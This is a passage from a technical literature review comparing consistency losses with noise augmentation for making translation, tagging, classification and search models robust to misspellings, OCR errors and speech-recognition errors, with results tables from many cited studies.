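| All three losses, embedding noise | 44.44 | 35.81 (−8.6) | 24.57 (−19.9) | 30.90 (−13.5) |

The models with all three losses scored higher in every test, but mostly because they already translated clean text better. Training with embedding noise left the drops in score on noisy text almost unchanged. Training with replaced words reduced the drop substantially only for replaced words, the noise the model was trained on. The method was therefore a good regulariser, meaning that it helped the model generalise to new sentences, but there is little sign that it made the model resistant to noise in general. R-Drop, which never alters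 the text, also improved translation, so better scores on clean text are weak evidence of robustness.

All these models were recurrent networks, which process a sentence one token at a time. The best of them scored 25.26 on the English–German test, where Transformers, which have since replaced recurrent networks, already scored 28.40.

### What plain character noise achieves

For typos, a consistency loss has to beat augmentation with well-chosen character noise. Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues provide a good baseline in *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation*. They left 60% of training words unchanged and made one random edit to each of the others: a deletion, insertion, substitution or swap, all equally common. They generated new typos in every pass through the data. Their model was a Transformer whose encoder builds word vectors from characters.

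The tests used real misspellings. The German and French ones came from corrections in Wikipedia's edit history, and the Czech ones came from corrected essays. All translations were into English.

| Source language | Words misspelled | Clean training | Training with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0% | 34.20 | 33.53 |
| | 9.7% | 27.93 | 31.32 |
| | 39.4% | 12.49 | 23.34 |
| French | 0% | 39.61 | 39.94 |
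| | 13.5% | 30.48 | 34.07 |
| | 53.7% | 11.48 | 19.43 |
| Czech | 0% | 27.48 | 27.09 |
| | 6.1% | 24.31 | 24.91 |
| | 24.5% | 16.64 | 18.91 |

On the text with the most misspellings, noise augmentation recovered half of the lost BLEU points in German and about a fifth in Czech. Scores on clean text changed by less than a point. The gains did not extend to Reddit posts, where scores fell by half a point from English to French and rose by half a point from French to English. The researchers point out that such posts contain few spelling errors and differ from standard text mainly in vocabulary and style.

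Results depend heavily on which edits the training noise includes. On the German test with the most misspellings, leaving out deletions cut the score from 23.34 to 14.96. Leaving out insertions cut it to 18.81 and leaving out substitutions to 20.23, but leaving out swaps lowered it by only 0.27 points. Training with substitutions alone gave slightly worse results than training on clean text, although substitutions helped when combined with the other edits.

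These differences are much larger than the 0.64 points from the discriminator. The results come from different models and tests, but they suggest improving the noise before adding a loss. They also show why a fair comparison must give both methods the same mixture of edits.

### The same misspellings with and without a consistency loss

In *Revisiting Robust Neural Machine Translation*, Passban, Saladi and Liu (2020) compared the two methods on Transformers with real misspellings. They trained models on 4.5 million English–German sentence pairs, then fine-tuned them for 50,000 steps. In half of the fine-tuning sentences, they replaced one word with a misspelling from published lists. For testing, they misspelled 5%, 10%, 20% or 30% of all words.

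Fine-tuning on these sentences with the original translations is noise augmentation. A variant called controlled denoising adds a consistency loss. A frozen copy of the encoder, trained on clean text, encodes the correct sentence, while the main encoder encodes the version that may contain a typo. Since the two versions can have different numbers of tokens, each input gets an extra token whose output vector represents the whole sentence. The consistency loss is the squared distance between these two vectors, with a weight of 0.25 against 0.75 for the translation loss.

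In the last two columns of the table, the number before the arrow is the BLEU score with noise augmentation, and the number after it is the score with the consistency loss added.

| Source text split into | Direction | No noise in training, 30% misspelled | Clean text | 30% misspelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subwords | English to German | 11.89 | 28.80 → 29.49 | 21.84 → 22.63 |
| Subwords | German to English | 11.48 | 28.46 → 28.52 | 27.51 → 27.50 |
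| Whole words | English to German | 5.99 | 29.21 → 29.03 | 17.79 → 16.75 |
| Whole words | German to English | 12.00 | 27.16 → 27.10 | 25.83 → 25.57 |
| Characters | English to German | 15.01 | 27.24 → 27.29 | 23.36 → 23.37 |
| Characters | German to English | 15.93 | 27.31 → 27.26 | 26.49 → 26.40 |

Noise augmentation raised scores on heavily misspelled text by 8 to 16 points. The consistency loss raised scores by 0.8 points in one setting, lowered them by 1.0 in another, and made little difference in the rest. Averaged over all six settings and five noise rates, its effect was almost exactly zero.

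The setting where the consistency loss helped, English-to-German translation with subwords, is the most relevant to practice because most systems use subword tokenizers. But the gain was about the same on clean text (0.69 points) as on misspelled text (0.56 to 0.79 points). Between clean text and the highest noise rate, the score fell by 6.96 points with augmentation alone and by 6.86 with the consistency loss. The consistency loss therefore made translations slightly better overall but almost no more robust to typos. Cheng and colleagues' result with embedding noise was similar in this respect.

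The design of the loss may be partly to blame. The loss compares sentence vectors, but the decoder receives only the other tokens' states. Matching the vectors can therefore help translation only indirectly, through the parameters that produce both the vectors and the states. A loss that aligned each word's states would act on what the decoder uses, but Passban and colleagues did not test one.

The test also favours augmentation because its misspellings came from the same lists as those used in training, so a model could learn many of them individually. This may be why the augmented German–English model with subwords lost less than one point when 30% of the words were misspelled. A test with misspellings absent from training would show whether a consistency loss helps more with unfamiliar errors, as it did in the image experiments of Laermann and colleagues.

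Passban and colleagues also tried two ways of teaching the model to correct spelling while it translates. One appends the correct form of each misspelled word to the target translation during training. The other gives the decoder a separate final layer that outputs the correct forms and has its own loss. With subwords, the separate layer improved German–English scores by 0.1 to 0.2 points over augmentation at every noise rate, but lowered English–German scores by up to 0.4 at the higher rates. The researchers found that none of their methods was clearly the best.

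### Errors from speech recognition

Systems that translate speech often transcribe it first and then translate the transcript, including any errors. These errors differ from typos in that most are correctly spelled words, like "weak" for "week". Speech recognisers confuse words that sound alike, omit or repeat words, and leave out punctuation.

In *Breaking the Data Barrier*, Cheng, Fang and colleagues (2019; not the team behind adversarial stability training) ran a speech recogniser on recorded TED talks and paired each automatic transcript with the human one. They added two losses. The first, with weight $\alpha$, used a discriminator to compare the encoder's states for the two transcripts. The second, with weight $\beta$, trained the model to translate the automatic transcript in the same way as the human one, using the model's own translation of the human transcript as the target.

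This second loss is self-teaching, although the researchers call it data augmentation. Its target is a complete translation instead of a probability for each possible word. The paired transcripts need no human translation, which is useful because few of the large collections of transcribed speech include translations.

The starting model scored 19.05 BLEU when translating automatic transcripts of English talks into German. The table shows the scores after training with both added losses.

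| | $\beta$ = 0.1 | $\beta$ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $\alpha$ = 0.1 | 20.67 | 21.66 |
| $\alpha$ = 0.5 | 20.75 | 21.88 |

Raising the weight of the self-teaching loss from 0.1 to 0.5 added 1.0 to 1.1 points, while the same increase for the discriminator added only 0.1 to 0.2. When the team trained with each loss separately, the discriminator improved on the starting model at all three weights they tried, but larger weights made training less stable and brought no significant further gain. The self-teaching loss brought what they describe as a huge improvement, although a large weight could harm translations of correct transcripts.

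As in the Chinese–English ablation, most of the improvement came from training the decoder on noisy input, and less came from the discriminator. The self-teaching result also supports consistency training, broadly defined, because the target came from the model's output on the clean text. But *Breaking the Data Barrier* does not compare that target with a human translation, even though the talks used for this stage came from a collection that includes translations. That comparison would have shown whether self-teaching is as good as ordinary noise augmentation or only a substitute when translations are missing.

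The same team also reimplemented adversarial stability training with Gaussian noise in the embeddings. It gained only 0.18 points on the automatic transcripts, while their best model, trained on a speech recogniser's actual errors, gained 2.83. The two systems may differ in other details, but the gap again suggests that the choice of noise matters more than the discriminator.

### Two ways of splitting the same word

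A consistency loss can also compare two splits of a correctly spelled text. Subword tokenizers normally split a word in one fixed way, but most words have several possible splits. "Doctor" could be a single token or "doct" and "or". Sampling different splits during training augments the data without changing its spelling. Translation researchers had already found that this improves a model, especially on text from an unfamiliar domain.

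Wang, Ruder and Neubig (2021), in *Multi-view Subword Regularization*, added a consistency loss to subword regularization. Their objective applies the task loss to the standard subword split and to a random one, each with weight ½, and adds the KL divergence between the two predictions. They fine-tuned multilingual encoders on English examples and measured performance in other languages on sentence classification, named entity recognition and question answering, but did not test translation.

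The ablation on multilingual BERT removed one part of the objective at a time. The scores are averages over five tasks, and each experiment used five random seeds.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| Standard split only | 67.3 |
| Random split only | 68.0 |
| Standard split and consistency loss (replacing) | 67.7 |
| Both splits, no consistency loss (augmentation) | 68.2 |
| Both splits and consistency loss (adding) | 68.8 |

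This experiment unusually includes both the replacing and the adding design. Replacing the task loss on the random split with a consistency loss was worse than augmentation, while adding the consistency loss to augmentation improved it by 0.6 points. We would expect this order if the true label is the better target but agreement between the predictions also helps.

The replacing design was at a disadvantage, though, because its consistency loss kept the weight of 0.2 that Wang and colleagues had chosen for the full objective. The random split therefore influenced training less than it did under augmentation. Almost all of the design's deficit came from question answering, and it scored slightly higher than augmentation on inference between sentences (66.7% against 66.5%).

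Wang and colleagues suggest that the added loss helps because it makes the model less overconfident and because it brings the model's predictions closer to the average of two separate models, one trained on standard splits and one on random splits. Consistent with the first reason, the largest gains in named entity recognition were on examples where the model was uncertain. Neither explanation depends on how the two inputs differ, so both could apply to typos.

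In other ways, random splits are easier to handle than typos. Splitting "doctor" into "doct" and "or" keeps every letter in order, so no information is lost and the correct label cannot change. A typo such as "doctro" alters the spelling, and some typos produce a different word. A model trained on random splits may learn what the fragment "doct" usually means, which should help with "doctro", but its training doesn't cover missing or swapped letters.

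Wang and colleagues also have a different purpose, which is to improve the model on ordinary input, mainly in languages whose words the tokenizer breaks into many pieces. They use the random splits only in training and the standard split at test time, so their model never has to process the altered version of a text when it is tested. With typos, users type the altered version, so improving the model on clean text alone would not solve the problem.

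### How robust are newer translation models without these losses?

The translation experiments above used models from 2018 to 2020, which lost much of their quality on misspelled text. Peters and Martins (2024), in *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?*, tested whether that is still true. They compared four kinds of system:

- OPUS models, which are small Transformers trained for one language pair each (74 to 235 million parameters)
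- NLLB, a translation model for 202 languages (3.3 billion parameters)
- Tower, a language model fine-tuned to follow instructions, including translation (7 billion parameters)
- GPT-3.5, a commercial model whose size and training data are not public

They misspelled 10% to 100% of the words, with one typo in each, and scored the translations with COMET, a learned measure of translation quality. They then fitted a straight line to the scores to estimate how many COMET points a system would lose if every word contained a typo. The table shows these losses for English to German.

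| System | Score on clean text | Swapped letters | Missing letter | Doubled letter | Neighbouring key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS | 84.6 | −73.6 | −69.4 | −56.4 | −74.1 |
| NLLB | 87.8 | −22.5 | −22.1 | −3.7 | −26.2 |
| Tower | 88.2 | −19.4 | −18.4 | −3.2 | −28.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 88.5 | −3.9 | −6.6 | −1.1 | −8.2 |

The newer systems are far more robust, and not only because they translate better. From French to English, OPUS and NLLB score nearly the same on clean text (89.21 and 89.25), but if every word had swapped letters, OPUS would lose 66 points and NLLB 21. According to Peters and Martins, none of the open systems used techniques designed to produce robustness, but nobody outside OpenAI can check whether GPT-3.5 did.

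It is unclear why some models handle typos better than others. Size alone does not explain it. M2M, a multilingual model with 1.2 billion parameters, degraded nearly as much as OPUS when letters were swapped, while an NLLB model of about the same size was almost as robust as the largest one. The tokenizer does not explain it either. Typos with neighbouring keys raised the number of tokens per English word from 1.25 to 2.71 for OPUS and from 1.24 to 2.23 for GPT-3.5. Words were therefore badly fragmented for GPT-3.5 too, but it lost only about a ninth as many points as OPUS from English to German. One plausible cause is that newer training data contain many naturally occurring misspellings, which would act as unplanned noise augmentation.

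Robustness still varies with the language and the direction of translation. From Korean to English, GPT-3.5 would lose 21 points to swapped letters, compared with 4 to 7 for the other language pairs. Tower is more robust to swapped letters when translating from English than into it, while NLLB shows the opposite pattern for German, French and Portuguese. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern as Tower's in Gemma, Qwen and OLMo, which are also general language models. Such models learn mostly from English text, so they may have seen more English typos. That would explain why misspelled English input harms them less, but not why NLLB differs.

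Better models also benefit less from any remedy for misspellings. Peters and Martins found that correcting the spelling before translation helped against artificial typos, but much less with the stronger systems. The same is likely to apply to a consistency loss. If 10% of the words contain swapped letters, the fitted line gives a drop of about 7 COMET points for OPUS, 2 for Tower and 0.4 for GPT-3.5. Suppose further training eliminated Tower's drop and the consistency term accounted for 30% of the improvement, its share in the Chinese–English ablation. The term would then add about 0.6 points, and less in practice, because no training method eliminates the drop completely.

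## Which wins in text labelling and classification?

In named entity recognition, plain noise augmentation usually beats stability training by about one F1 point on noisy text. The best evidence comes from Namysl and colleagues, who compared the two objectives directly under character noise. They used the replacing design, which compares the true label and the model's own output on clean text as training targets. There is much less evidence on classifying whole sentences.

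### The same noisy copies with two targets

A tagger trained only on clean text can mislabel a misspelled name. In one test sentence, where "Brazil" was misspelled as "Brazland", the standard tagger labelled it a person, while a tagger trained with noise still labelled it a location.

Namysl and colleagues trained taggers on the English and German versions of CoNLL 2003 and on GermEval 2014, a larger German collection. Each tagger was a recurrent network with a conditional random field on top. It read word vectors from pretrained models, which stayed frozen except for some small character embeddings. Both training methods could therefore mostly change only how the later layers processed the vectors of misspelled words, not the vectors themselves.

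The training noise had a total rate of 10%, which gives a five-letter word about a 42% chance of containing at least one edit. Both objectives weighted their second term by $\alpha = 1$, and training lasted up to 100 passes through the data.

The test noise came from other sources. The researchers measured how often an optical character recognition (OCR) program confuses each pair of characters in scanned documents and inserted errors at those rates. They also used two published lists of misspellings, here called A (from Belinkov and Bisk) and B (from Edizel and colleagues). In the English test text, the OCR errors affected 8.9% of the characters, list A 16.5% and list B 9.8%.

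The next table gives F1 scores for the best English tagger in this comparison. The tagger combines GloVe word vectors with FLAIR, a character-level language model.

| Training | Clean | OCR errors | Misspellings A | Misspellings B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.05 | 76.44 | 75.09 | 87.57 |
| Noise augmentation | 92.56 | 84.79 | 83.57 | 90.50 |
| Stability training | 91.99 | 84.39 | 82.43 | 90.19 |

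Both methods recovered about half of the performance lost to the OCR errors and list A. The difference between the methods is small by comparison. On the OCR errors it is about as large as the variation between repeated tests, but on list A it is clearer.

The pattern holds for most of the other taggers. The table below shows the F1 score with stability training minus the score with augmentation, so a positive number means stability training did better.

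| Data and input vectors | Clean | OCR errors | Misspellings A | Misspellings B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, FLAIR + GloVe | −0.57 | −0.40 | −1.14 | −0.31 |
| English, BERT | +0.11 | −1.12 | −1.98 | +0.31 |
| English, ELMo | −0.07 | −0.23 | −0.86 | −0.01 |
| English, GloVe + characters | −0.62 | −0.76 | −1.40 | −0.35 |
| German CoNLL, FLAIR + FastText | −0.13 | −0.82 | −0.63 | +0.11 |
| German CoNLL, FastText + characters | −0.44 | +0.05 | −0.89 | +0.19 |
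| GermEval, FLAIR + FastText | −0.41 | −1.87 | −2.92 | −2.24 |
| GermEval, FastText + characters | −0.68 | −1.45 | −2.60 | −3.26 |

Augmentation scored higher in 19 of the 24 tests on noisy text, stability training scored higher in four, and one was practically a tie. Stability training's largest win was with BERT on list B, where it scored 86.52 and augmentation scored 86.21. On average, augmentation raised the noisy scores by 8.3 points over standard training. Stability training raised them by 7.3 points, nearly 90% as much, without using any labels on misspelled text.

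The researchers ran each experiment five times because the random test noise makes the scores vary. They report no variation for clean text, so the repeats probably drew new test noise without retraining the taggers. If so, the spread understates how much the scores could vary with retraining. The large number of taggers partly makes up for this, since augmentation would be unlikely to win so consistently by chance.

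### Why might the label be the better target?

The linear theorem favours consistency training when consistency is a strict constraint. A weight of 1 is far from strict, so this result does not contradict the theorem. The taggers were also trained on 12,000 to 24,000 labelled sentences, with new typos in every pass, as the group's later paper confirms. With so many labels and misspelled copies, the theory predicts little advantage for consistency training.

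That explains why stability training might only tie with data augmentation, but not why it lost. One possible reason is that the noisy copies had less influence on training. The consistency loss has no gradient on the noisy copy once the two predictions match, so giving both losses the same $\alpha$ doesn't make them equally strong.

The conditional random field may be another reason. It learns how labels should follow one another from both clean and noisy sentences under augmentation, but only from clean sentences under stability training, because the consistency loss acts on the scores it takes as input. A comparison with an ordinary softmax output would show whether this matters, but Namysl and colleagues did not run one.

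GermEval accounts for much of the average gap. Augmentation was ahead by 2.4 points on its six noisy tests, compared with 0.6 points on the other 18. The wrong-teacher problem may contribute, because GermEval has twelve entity classes, compared with CoNLL's four, and some have only a few dozen training examples. A tagger's predictions on clean text are likely to be poor targets for such classes. But the classes with fewer than 1,000 training examples make up only about 7% of GermEval's test entities, so they can't explain a gap of this size on their own.

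### Loss weight and noise rate

Namysl and colleagues call their main settings rather arbitrary. To see how much the settings matter, they trained more taggers with FLAIR and GloVe vectors on the English data, varying the loss weight and the amount of training noise.

Loss weights between 0.5 and 2 worked best, and a weight of 5 lowered scores on clean text. Training noise between 10% and 30% worked best, roughly the range in which a person can still infer the right label. Any amount of training noise was better than none when the test text contained natural errors. Training on the OCR program's actual error rates instead of equally likely edits improved scores slightly at most.

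The main comparison used a weight of 1 and 10% noise, which are within both ranges, so it is unlikely that one badly chosen value ruined stability training. However, the researchers did not tune each method on every data set before comparing them. Tuning can determine which method wins when results are close, as it did in the image experiments of Yang and colleagues.

### Learned OCR errors give the same order

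A year later, the same team repeated the comparison with more realistic noise in *Empirical Error Modeling Improves Robustness of Noisy Neural Sequence Labeling* (Namysl, Behnke and Köhler, 2021). They turned 10 million sentences into images, using 90 fonts and random distortions, and ran the OCR program Tesseract on them. They then trained a translation model to add Tesseract's typical errors to correct text. Unlike the earlier noise, these errors are spread unevenly, as in scanned documents, where some passages are perfect and others almost unreadable.

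The team trained taggers on the output of this error generator and tested them on named entity recognition, measured by F1, and part-of-speech tagging, measured by accuracy. The table shows results for the word-by-word version of the generator. "Distorted" means the team bent the image of the text before Tesseract read it, and "grainy" means they added noise to the pixels.

| Test text | Entities: standard | Augmentation | Stability | Parts of speech: standard | Augmentation | Stability |
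|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 92.54 | 92.76 | 92.24 | 96.96 | 96.76 | 96.65 |
| Tesseract 3 | 80.48 | 85.38 | 84.25 | 86.75 | 91.44 | 91.36 |
| Tesseract 4, distorted and grainy | 84.71 | 89.39 | 88.24 | 86.97 | 93.65 | 93.34 |
| Tesseract 4, distorted | 85.62 | 89.99 | 88.91 | 88.30 | 94.19 | 93.97 |
| Tesseract 4, grainy | 91.50 | 92.37 | 91.86 | 94.34 | 96.26 | 96.14 |

Augmentation was ahead on every noisy test set, and with the two other noise generators the team tried. Its average lead over all 24 noisy comparisons was 0.8 points for entities and 0.2 for parts of speech. These figures are more reliable than those from 2020 because the team trained each tagger five times from different starting values. On the distorted and grainy text, the 1.15-point gap for entities is several times the variation between runs, but some of the gaps for parts of speech are within that variation.

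The small gap for parts of speech is expected from the gradients, since the two targets differ little when a tagger gets 97% of the words right on clean text. The two tasks are scored differently, though. An entity counts as correct only if the tagger finds all of its words, so small differences between predictions can have larger effects on the entity score.

The methods ranked in the same order on human misspellings, although the generator had learned only from OCR errors. On misspelled English entities, augmentation scored 90.92, stability training 90.19 and standard training 88.79.

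Changing the frozen word vectors made more difference than changing the objective. Namysl and colleagues retrained FLAIR on Tesseract's output, then trained taggers on the new vectors. On the distorted and grainy text, the new vectors raised the score with standard training from 84.71 to 88.17. This is about the same as augmentation with equally likely edits and the old vectors (88.01), even though the standard tagger trained only on clean text. With the new vectors, augmentation reached 90.12 and stability training 89.32. The new vectors therefore added about two points under either objective, while switching objectives changed the score by 0.8.

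### Adding a loss when the noisy text already has a target

Namysl and colleagues noticed that stability training was slightly better at recognising locations and augmentation at recognising organisations. They suggested combining the two losses but never trained with both at once.

Cooper Stickland, Sengupta and colleagues (2022), in *Robustification of Multilingual Language Models to Real-world Noise in Crosslingual Zero-shot Settings*, tested a combination of this kind. They started from XLM-R, a multilingual text encoder, and continued its pretraining on sentences from Wikipedia before and after an editor had revised them. They also used sentences by language learners, paired with a native speaker's corrections. In pretraining, the model sees a sentence with 15% of its tokens hidden and has to predict them. The researchers applied this task to both versions of each sentence and added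 a contrastive loss, which treats the two versions as a positive pair:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{contrastive}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{hidden tokens}}(\tilde x) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{hidden tokens}}(x).$$

They call this Robust Contrastive Pretraining. For comparison, they trained a second model for the same 25,000 steps without the contrastive term, which amounts to noise augmentation during pretraining.

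They then fine-tuned the models on English task data and tested them in several languages. They created the test noise by replacing correct words with errors from Wikipedia's edit history. Language experts had judged at least 95% of the noisy sentences realistic at the chosen noise rates. The scores are averages over the languages and five runs.

| Task on noisy text | XLM-R | Noisy pretraining | Noisy pretraining and contrastive loss |
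|---|---|---|---|
| Intent of a travel request (accuracy) | 89.65 | 93.10 | 93.80 |
| Details in a travel request (F1) | 62.30 | 67.47 | 67.45 |
| Intent of a general request (accuracy) | 90.46 | 93.98 | 93.79 |
| Details in a general request (F1) | 61.63 | 66.67 | 67.69 |
| Named entities (F1) | 69.48 | 72.32 | 72.37 |
| Inference between sentences (accuracy) | 74.38 | 74.83 | 75.06 |

Noisy pretraining raised the scores by an average of 3.4 points, and the contrastive loss added another 0.3. The contrastive loss raised the score by a point on one task and made little or no difference on most of the others. This resembles the translation results.

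The paper's headline figures are much larger, including a gain of 18.4 points, from 62.30 to 80.68, for labelling details in travel requests. But that model was also trained on English data with added typos and other noise, and this data alone raised the score to 74.62. The researchers did not test this data with noisy pretraining but without the contrastive loss, so the 18.4-point gain does not show how much the loss contributes.

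On several tasks, performance improved about as much on clean text as on misspelled text, and Cooper Stickland and colleagues conclude that their method mostly makes the representations better in general. Their training pairs support this conclusion, because some edits rephrased the sentence as well as changing its spelling. They also report that Sengupta and colleagues had earlier found adversarial logit pairing less effective than augmentation. Adversarial logit pairing matches a model's logits for an original and an altered input during task training.

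There is one more favourable result for the added loss. Xu, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Learning for Text Classification with Multi-source Noise Simulation*, fine-tuned classifiers for handwritten text that an OCR program has transcribed. They generated many noisy copies of each clean text and ranked them by the cosine distance between the model's representations of the copy and the original. In each pass, they trained only on the clean texts and the copies with the largest distances. Their loss is

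$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{sim}},$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{sim}}$ is the cosine distance between the model's outputs for the two versions. The selected noisy copies share the labels of their originals, so this appears to be the adding design. In an ablation on one of their data sets, the similarity loss raised F1 by 4.1 points in one comparison and by 2.3 in another.

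These gains are larger than those in most other experiments. One possible reason is the selection of hard copies. A consistency loss has little to correct when the model already treats most copies like their originals, but the selected copies are those with the greatest disagreement. The risk is that some of them no longer mean the same thing as the original. In one of the paper's examples, the OCR program turned a Chinese sentence meaning "The tortoise meditated" into one meaning "Jet black box", and the model can't be expected to give the same answer for both.

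### Sentence classification without training on typos

Two other studies of sentence classification often appear in this literature. They test other ways of keeping a prediction stable, but neither trains on typos.

Li, Cohn and Baldwin (2016), in *Learning Robust Representations of Text*, do without an altered copy. They penalise how quickly the task loss $L$ changes when the hidden vector $h$ of a sentence changes:

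$$\mathcal{L} = L + \lambda\left\|\frac{\partial L}{\partial h}\right\|.$$

A small shift $\delta$ in the hidden vector changes the loss by about $\delta\cdot\partial L/\partial h$. If the derivative has a small norm, no small shift in any direction can change the loss by much.

This penalty resembles a consistency loss, but it depends on the label. Suppose a linear classifier with weight vectors $w_a$ and $w_b$ reads $h$, and class $a$ is correct. If the model gives the wrong class the probability $p_b$, then

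$$\left\|\frac{\partial L}{\partial h}\right\| = p_b\,\|w_a-w_b\|.$$

With a distance of 10 between the weight vectors, the penalty is 3 when the model is 70% sure of the right class and 0.1 when it is 99% sure. Training can therefore reduce the penalty by making the weights smaller or by making the correct prediction more confident. The penalty has little effect on sentences that the model already classifies correctly with high confidence. It also doesn't cover typos well in principle, because the derivative describes only small shifts in the hidden vector, and a single typo can cause a large one.

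Li and colleagues trained a convolutional network on four collections of short texts, most of them reviews. In the test texts, they replaced up to 30% of the words with a symbol for an unknown word, as a stand-in for typos and slang. At the highest rate, the penalty at its best setting raised accuracy by 0.2 to 1.7 percentage points over ordinary training, and by 0.1 to 0.6 over the best setting of dropout. The penalty helped more when the test texts were about a different subject from the training texts. A model trained on film reviews classified 67.5% of product reviews correctly without the penalty and 72.0% with it, although dropout alone achieved 71.6%. Li and colleagues did not compare the penalty with augmentation, because they did not train a model on labelled texts with missing words.

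Park and colleagues do use altered copies. Their method picks a quarter of the tokens in a text at random, and a language model proposes the ten replacements that best fit the context for each one. The method then uses the gradient to estimate which replacement would change the classifier's prediction most, inserts it, and trains the classifier to give the same prediction as for the original text. The comparison below uses the same procedure, but with a replacement chosen at random from the ten candidates.

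| Labelled texts per topic | News: random | News: most disruptive | Yahoo questions: random | Yahoo questions: most disruptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 83.8% | 86.2% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| 200 | 89.3% | 89.8% | 70.8% | 71.7% |
| 2,500 | 91.8% | 92.3% | 73.8% | 74.1% |

Searching for disruptive replacements added more than two points when labels were scarce and half a point or less when they were plentiful. With 10 labels per topic, random replacements and the paraphrases of Xie and colleagues both scored 83.8% on news. How the replacements were chosen thus mattered more than whether the text was altered by replacement or by paraphrase.

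The method also helped without any unlabelled text. On a test of inference between sentences that people had written to fool language models, it raised the accuracy of RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT, from 49.7% to 57.4%. But Park and colleagues again did not train a classifier on the same disruptive copies with the true labels, so their results support choosing disruptive copies but don't show whether the classifier should learn from its own prediction or from the label.

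Very few studies of sentence classification from 2022 to 2026 compare consistency losses with data augmentation on the same misspelled texts. The multilingual experiment of Cooper Stickland and colleagues, which added its loss before fine-tuning, comes closest. *FiRo* (Nguyen and Chen, 2023) instead restores the correct form of each word before classification, using context to choose from a small group of likely candidates. Nguyen and Chen report better results than their baselines on six classification tasks and one labelling task. Tang and colleagues used typos only for testing.

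### Random typos and the worst typo

All the comparisons above of the two objectives test typical errors. Someone who wants to get a message past a filter can search for a typo that changes the filter's decision. A model can give the same label to almost every misspelling of a sentence and still misclassify the one an attacker finds.

Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, give the example of the review "you've seen them a million times", which has 2,951 possible versions when up to three letters are replaced with neighbouring keys. One of their classifiers correctly classified the review as negative, but its prediction changed when "seen" became "sern".

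Suppose a classifier gives the right class a probability of 90% on the clean text and on all these versions except one, where the probability drops to 10%. The KL divergence for that version is 1.76, but the average over all versions is 0.0006, so the consistency loss is close to zero despite the failure. The program will also probably never train on that version. If it draws one random version in each of 100 passes, the chance that it ever draws this one is about 3%.

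The average divergence can guarantee that no version changes the decision only if it is extremely small. If there are two classes and the model gives one of them 90% probability on the clean text, the divergence must reach at least 0.37 before the decision changes. A single version can account for the whole sum, so the average over 2,951 versions would have to be below 0.37/2,951, or about 0.0001, to rule out a change. Longer texts have far more versions. One sentence in the film reviews that Huang and colleagues used had more than 1.4 million.

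The same reasoning applies to noise augmentation, which also averages over random copies. Huang and colleagues measured how well it protects small character-level networks, using a heuristic attack that follows gradients to find harmful typos and an exhaustive test of every permitted combination. The attacker could change up to three letters in a film review and two in a news article.

| Training | Reviews: clean | Reviews: heuristic attack | Reviews: exhaustive test | News: clean | News: exhaustive test |
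|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean text only | 79.8% | 36.5% | 10.3% | 89.5% | 65.1% |
| Random typos (augmentation) | 79.8% | 37.8% | 13.7% | 88.4% | 72.0% |
| Typos found by the attack | 79.0% | 74.9% | 25.8% | 90.5% | 81.6% |
| Bounds on all typos | 74.2% | 73.1% | 73.1% | 87.6% | 87.1% |

On film reviews, augmentation with random typos raised worst-case accuracy by only 3.4 percentage points. Jones and colleagues also found that augmentation gave BERT only weak protection. Exhaustive testing still finds typos that fool a model trained on those from the heuristic attack, though the model seems robust when tested with that attack alone. A consistency loss on such typos, like that of Park and colleagues, would probably have the same weakness, since it too learns only from the misspelled copies that its search finds.

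For the method in the last row of the table, the training program instead calculates a lower and an upper limit for every number in each layer of the network, valid for all permitted typos at once. At the output, it combines the lowest possible score for the right class with the highest possible scores for the others, and applies the ordinary task loss to this worst case. The method needs only two passes through the network to cover every permitted typo. It lowers accuracy on clean reviews by 5.6 points, less than the 10.1 points that Robust Encodings lost on average over other tasks, but still a large loss for protection against ordinary typing errors. The limits also become looser with every layer, and Huang and colleagues tested only shallow networks.

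The bound training is closer to noise augmentation than to a consistency loss, because it compares its worst case with the true label. None of these experiments trained a model for consistency on random typos and then tested it exhaustively. Judging by the averages, such a model would probably do about as badly as the augmented one.

*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) also shows a difference between typical and chosen typos, in tests of models that sort users' requests by intent. Random typos and mixed noise lowered the accuracy of Jev, a model available through an online service, by only 0.7 to 2.2 percentage points on average, but a few deliberately chosen typos could reverse confident decisions. Fine-tuning on clean text did not help with noise. Laya, a fine-tuned model, was more accurate than Jev on clean requests, by 1.2 points in English and 2.3 in Portuguese, but it was 2.7 points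 less accurate on English requests with the heaviest mixed noise.

Even random noise did more harm than the drop in accuracy suggests. The same audit chose confidence thresholds on clean requests so that decisions above them would be right 95% of the time. Those decisions met the target on new clean requests for every system, but missed it on noisy ones. Comparing training objectives by average accuracy alone would miss this failure, and Namysl and colleagues report only F1 in their experiments.

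## What do search models trained on misspelled queries show?

Consistency losses have worked best in search. Replacing the noisy task loss with a consistency loss has raised scores on misspelled queries in most tests, whereas in named entity recognition it usually lowered the F1 score by about a point. Plain augmentation still accounts for most of the improvement in search. The comparison between the two methods is also fairly well controlled there, because the main studies use the same typo generators for both.

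### How a typo changes the ranking

A dense retriever is a search system that represents every query and every passage as a vector. The score of passage $d$ for query $x$ is the inner product of their vectors,

$$s(x, d) = h(x)\cdot h(d),$$

and the system returns the passages with the highest scores. It can compute the passage vectors in advance, so it only has to encode the query when someone searches.

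Zhuang and Zuccon (2022), in *CharacterBERT and Self-Teaching for Improving the Robustness of Dense Retrievers*, trained dense retrievers on MS MARCO, a collection of 8.8 million passages with about half a million training queries from the Bing search engine. For each query, they assembled 128 candidate passages. One was labeled relevant, seven were unlabeled but ranked highly in a keyword search, and 120 belonged to the other queries in the batch. A softmax over the 128 scores turns ranking into classification with 128 classes, so noise augmentation and consistency losses both apply directly.

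Queries are short, so one typo can change much of the input. The average MS MARCO query has seven BERT tokens, and a typo in one word usually changes two or three of them.

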